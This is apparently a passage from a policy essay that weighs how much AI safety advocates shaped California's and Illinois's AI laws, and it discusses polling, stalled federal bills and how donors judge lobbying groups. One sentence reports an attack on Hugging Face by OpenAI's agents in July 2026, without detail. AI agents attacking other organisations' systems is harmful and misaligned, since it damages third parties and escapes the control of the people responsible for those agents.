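The argument about the experts is mistaken because endorsing an idea is different from originating it. SB 1047 already contained incident reports and whistleblower protections, so the experts can't have been the source of either. As Newsom's own advisers, they may have given him a reason to accept measures he had rejected as part of a stricter bill. That would still be an important contribution, but the sponsors' earlier work could also have affected the outcome.

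Revanur's argument about SB 1047 is plausible because the order of events fits. But Wiener and two other sponsors share the credit for the bill, and a governor worried about AI might have sought expert advice without it. Revanur also said in the interview that SB 1047 may have made things worse by being too aggressive too soon. The bill could have both prompted the expert report and hardened the industry's opposition.

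Revanur's claim about internal use is the most specific and so the easiest to check. The trade associations objected to the summaries, but that doesn't show who persuaded Wiener to keep them, or whether he ever considered dropping them. Revanur also described the provision imprecisely, as a channel through which lab employees can warn the state. It requires companies to send in summaries, and separate rules protect whistleblowers.

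She conceded that California might have passed "some kind of bill" without the advocates, but thought it could have been very different. The public record fits that view better than the stronger claim that the advocates caused the law. There is reasonably good evidence that the sponsors affected the text, but poor evidence that California would otherwise have had no law.

### What else changed in 2026

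Public opinion favored regulation before the recent laws. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that in April 2025, 58 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests. Such support makes it safer for legislators to vote for regulation, but it already existed in 2025, so it can't by itself explain why Illinois acted a year later or why Congress still hasn't.

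The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can't explain the state laws, because it began on July 11, 2026, five days after Illinois's governor signed the last of them. It may have helped the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced on July 23, although the FRONTIER Act developed from a draft published in June, before the attack.

In September, warnings from industry leaders caused much wider alarm, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election.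 If even that much alarm couldn't produce a federal law, it's hard to blame the safety groups' tactics for the lack of one.

Of the other possible causes, the companies' changed positions are the hardest to separate from the lobbying. OpenAI's support helped Illinois pass mandatory audits, and by September leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed independent watchdogs, as WYSO reported. If pressure from Encode helped change OpenAI's position, the company's support was partly Encode's achievement. Encode's Revanur said she wouldn't "overclaim". People inside OpenAI could say how much outside pressure mattered, but they have an interest in the answer.

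### What donors have published

Large donors probably know more about these groups than other outsiders do, but they publish little of what they know. For example, outsiders could not see the evidence behind funders' decisions to turn down the Center for AI Policy in 2025.

Most public assessments are informal. The donor who gave the Center $10,000 that year offered only a "best guess" about its value and hadn't reassessed the field since 2024. The Torchbearer Community's analysis of ControlAI has much better data, but the Community is a ControlAI partner, and its analysis measures signatures rather than changes in policy.

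In his fundraising appeal, the Center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, at least separated outputs from outcomes. The outputs included the meetings and 46 press appearances. The outcomes were much more modest: a few edits to bills that never passed, and three press releases in which a bill's sponsors quoted the group's endorsement. He also said the Center had helped shift press coverage from suspicion about the movement's funding to support for its proposals, but he gave no count of articles before and after, and the Washington Examiner was still attacking the movement's funding in 2026.

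Donors could get better evidence by asking independent observers, before each campaign begins, how likely the bill is to pass and what it will probably contain. They could then compare those forecasts with the results over many campaigns. Evaluating just one campaign could not distinguish a one-percentage-point increase in a bill's chance of passing from no effect, and an increase that small may still be worthwhile. If a group with ARI's 2024 budget of $2.6 million raised the chance of a strong federal law by that much, donors would be paying the equivalent of $260 million per law, which someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously might consider cheap.
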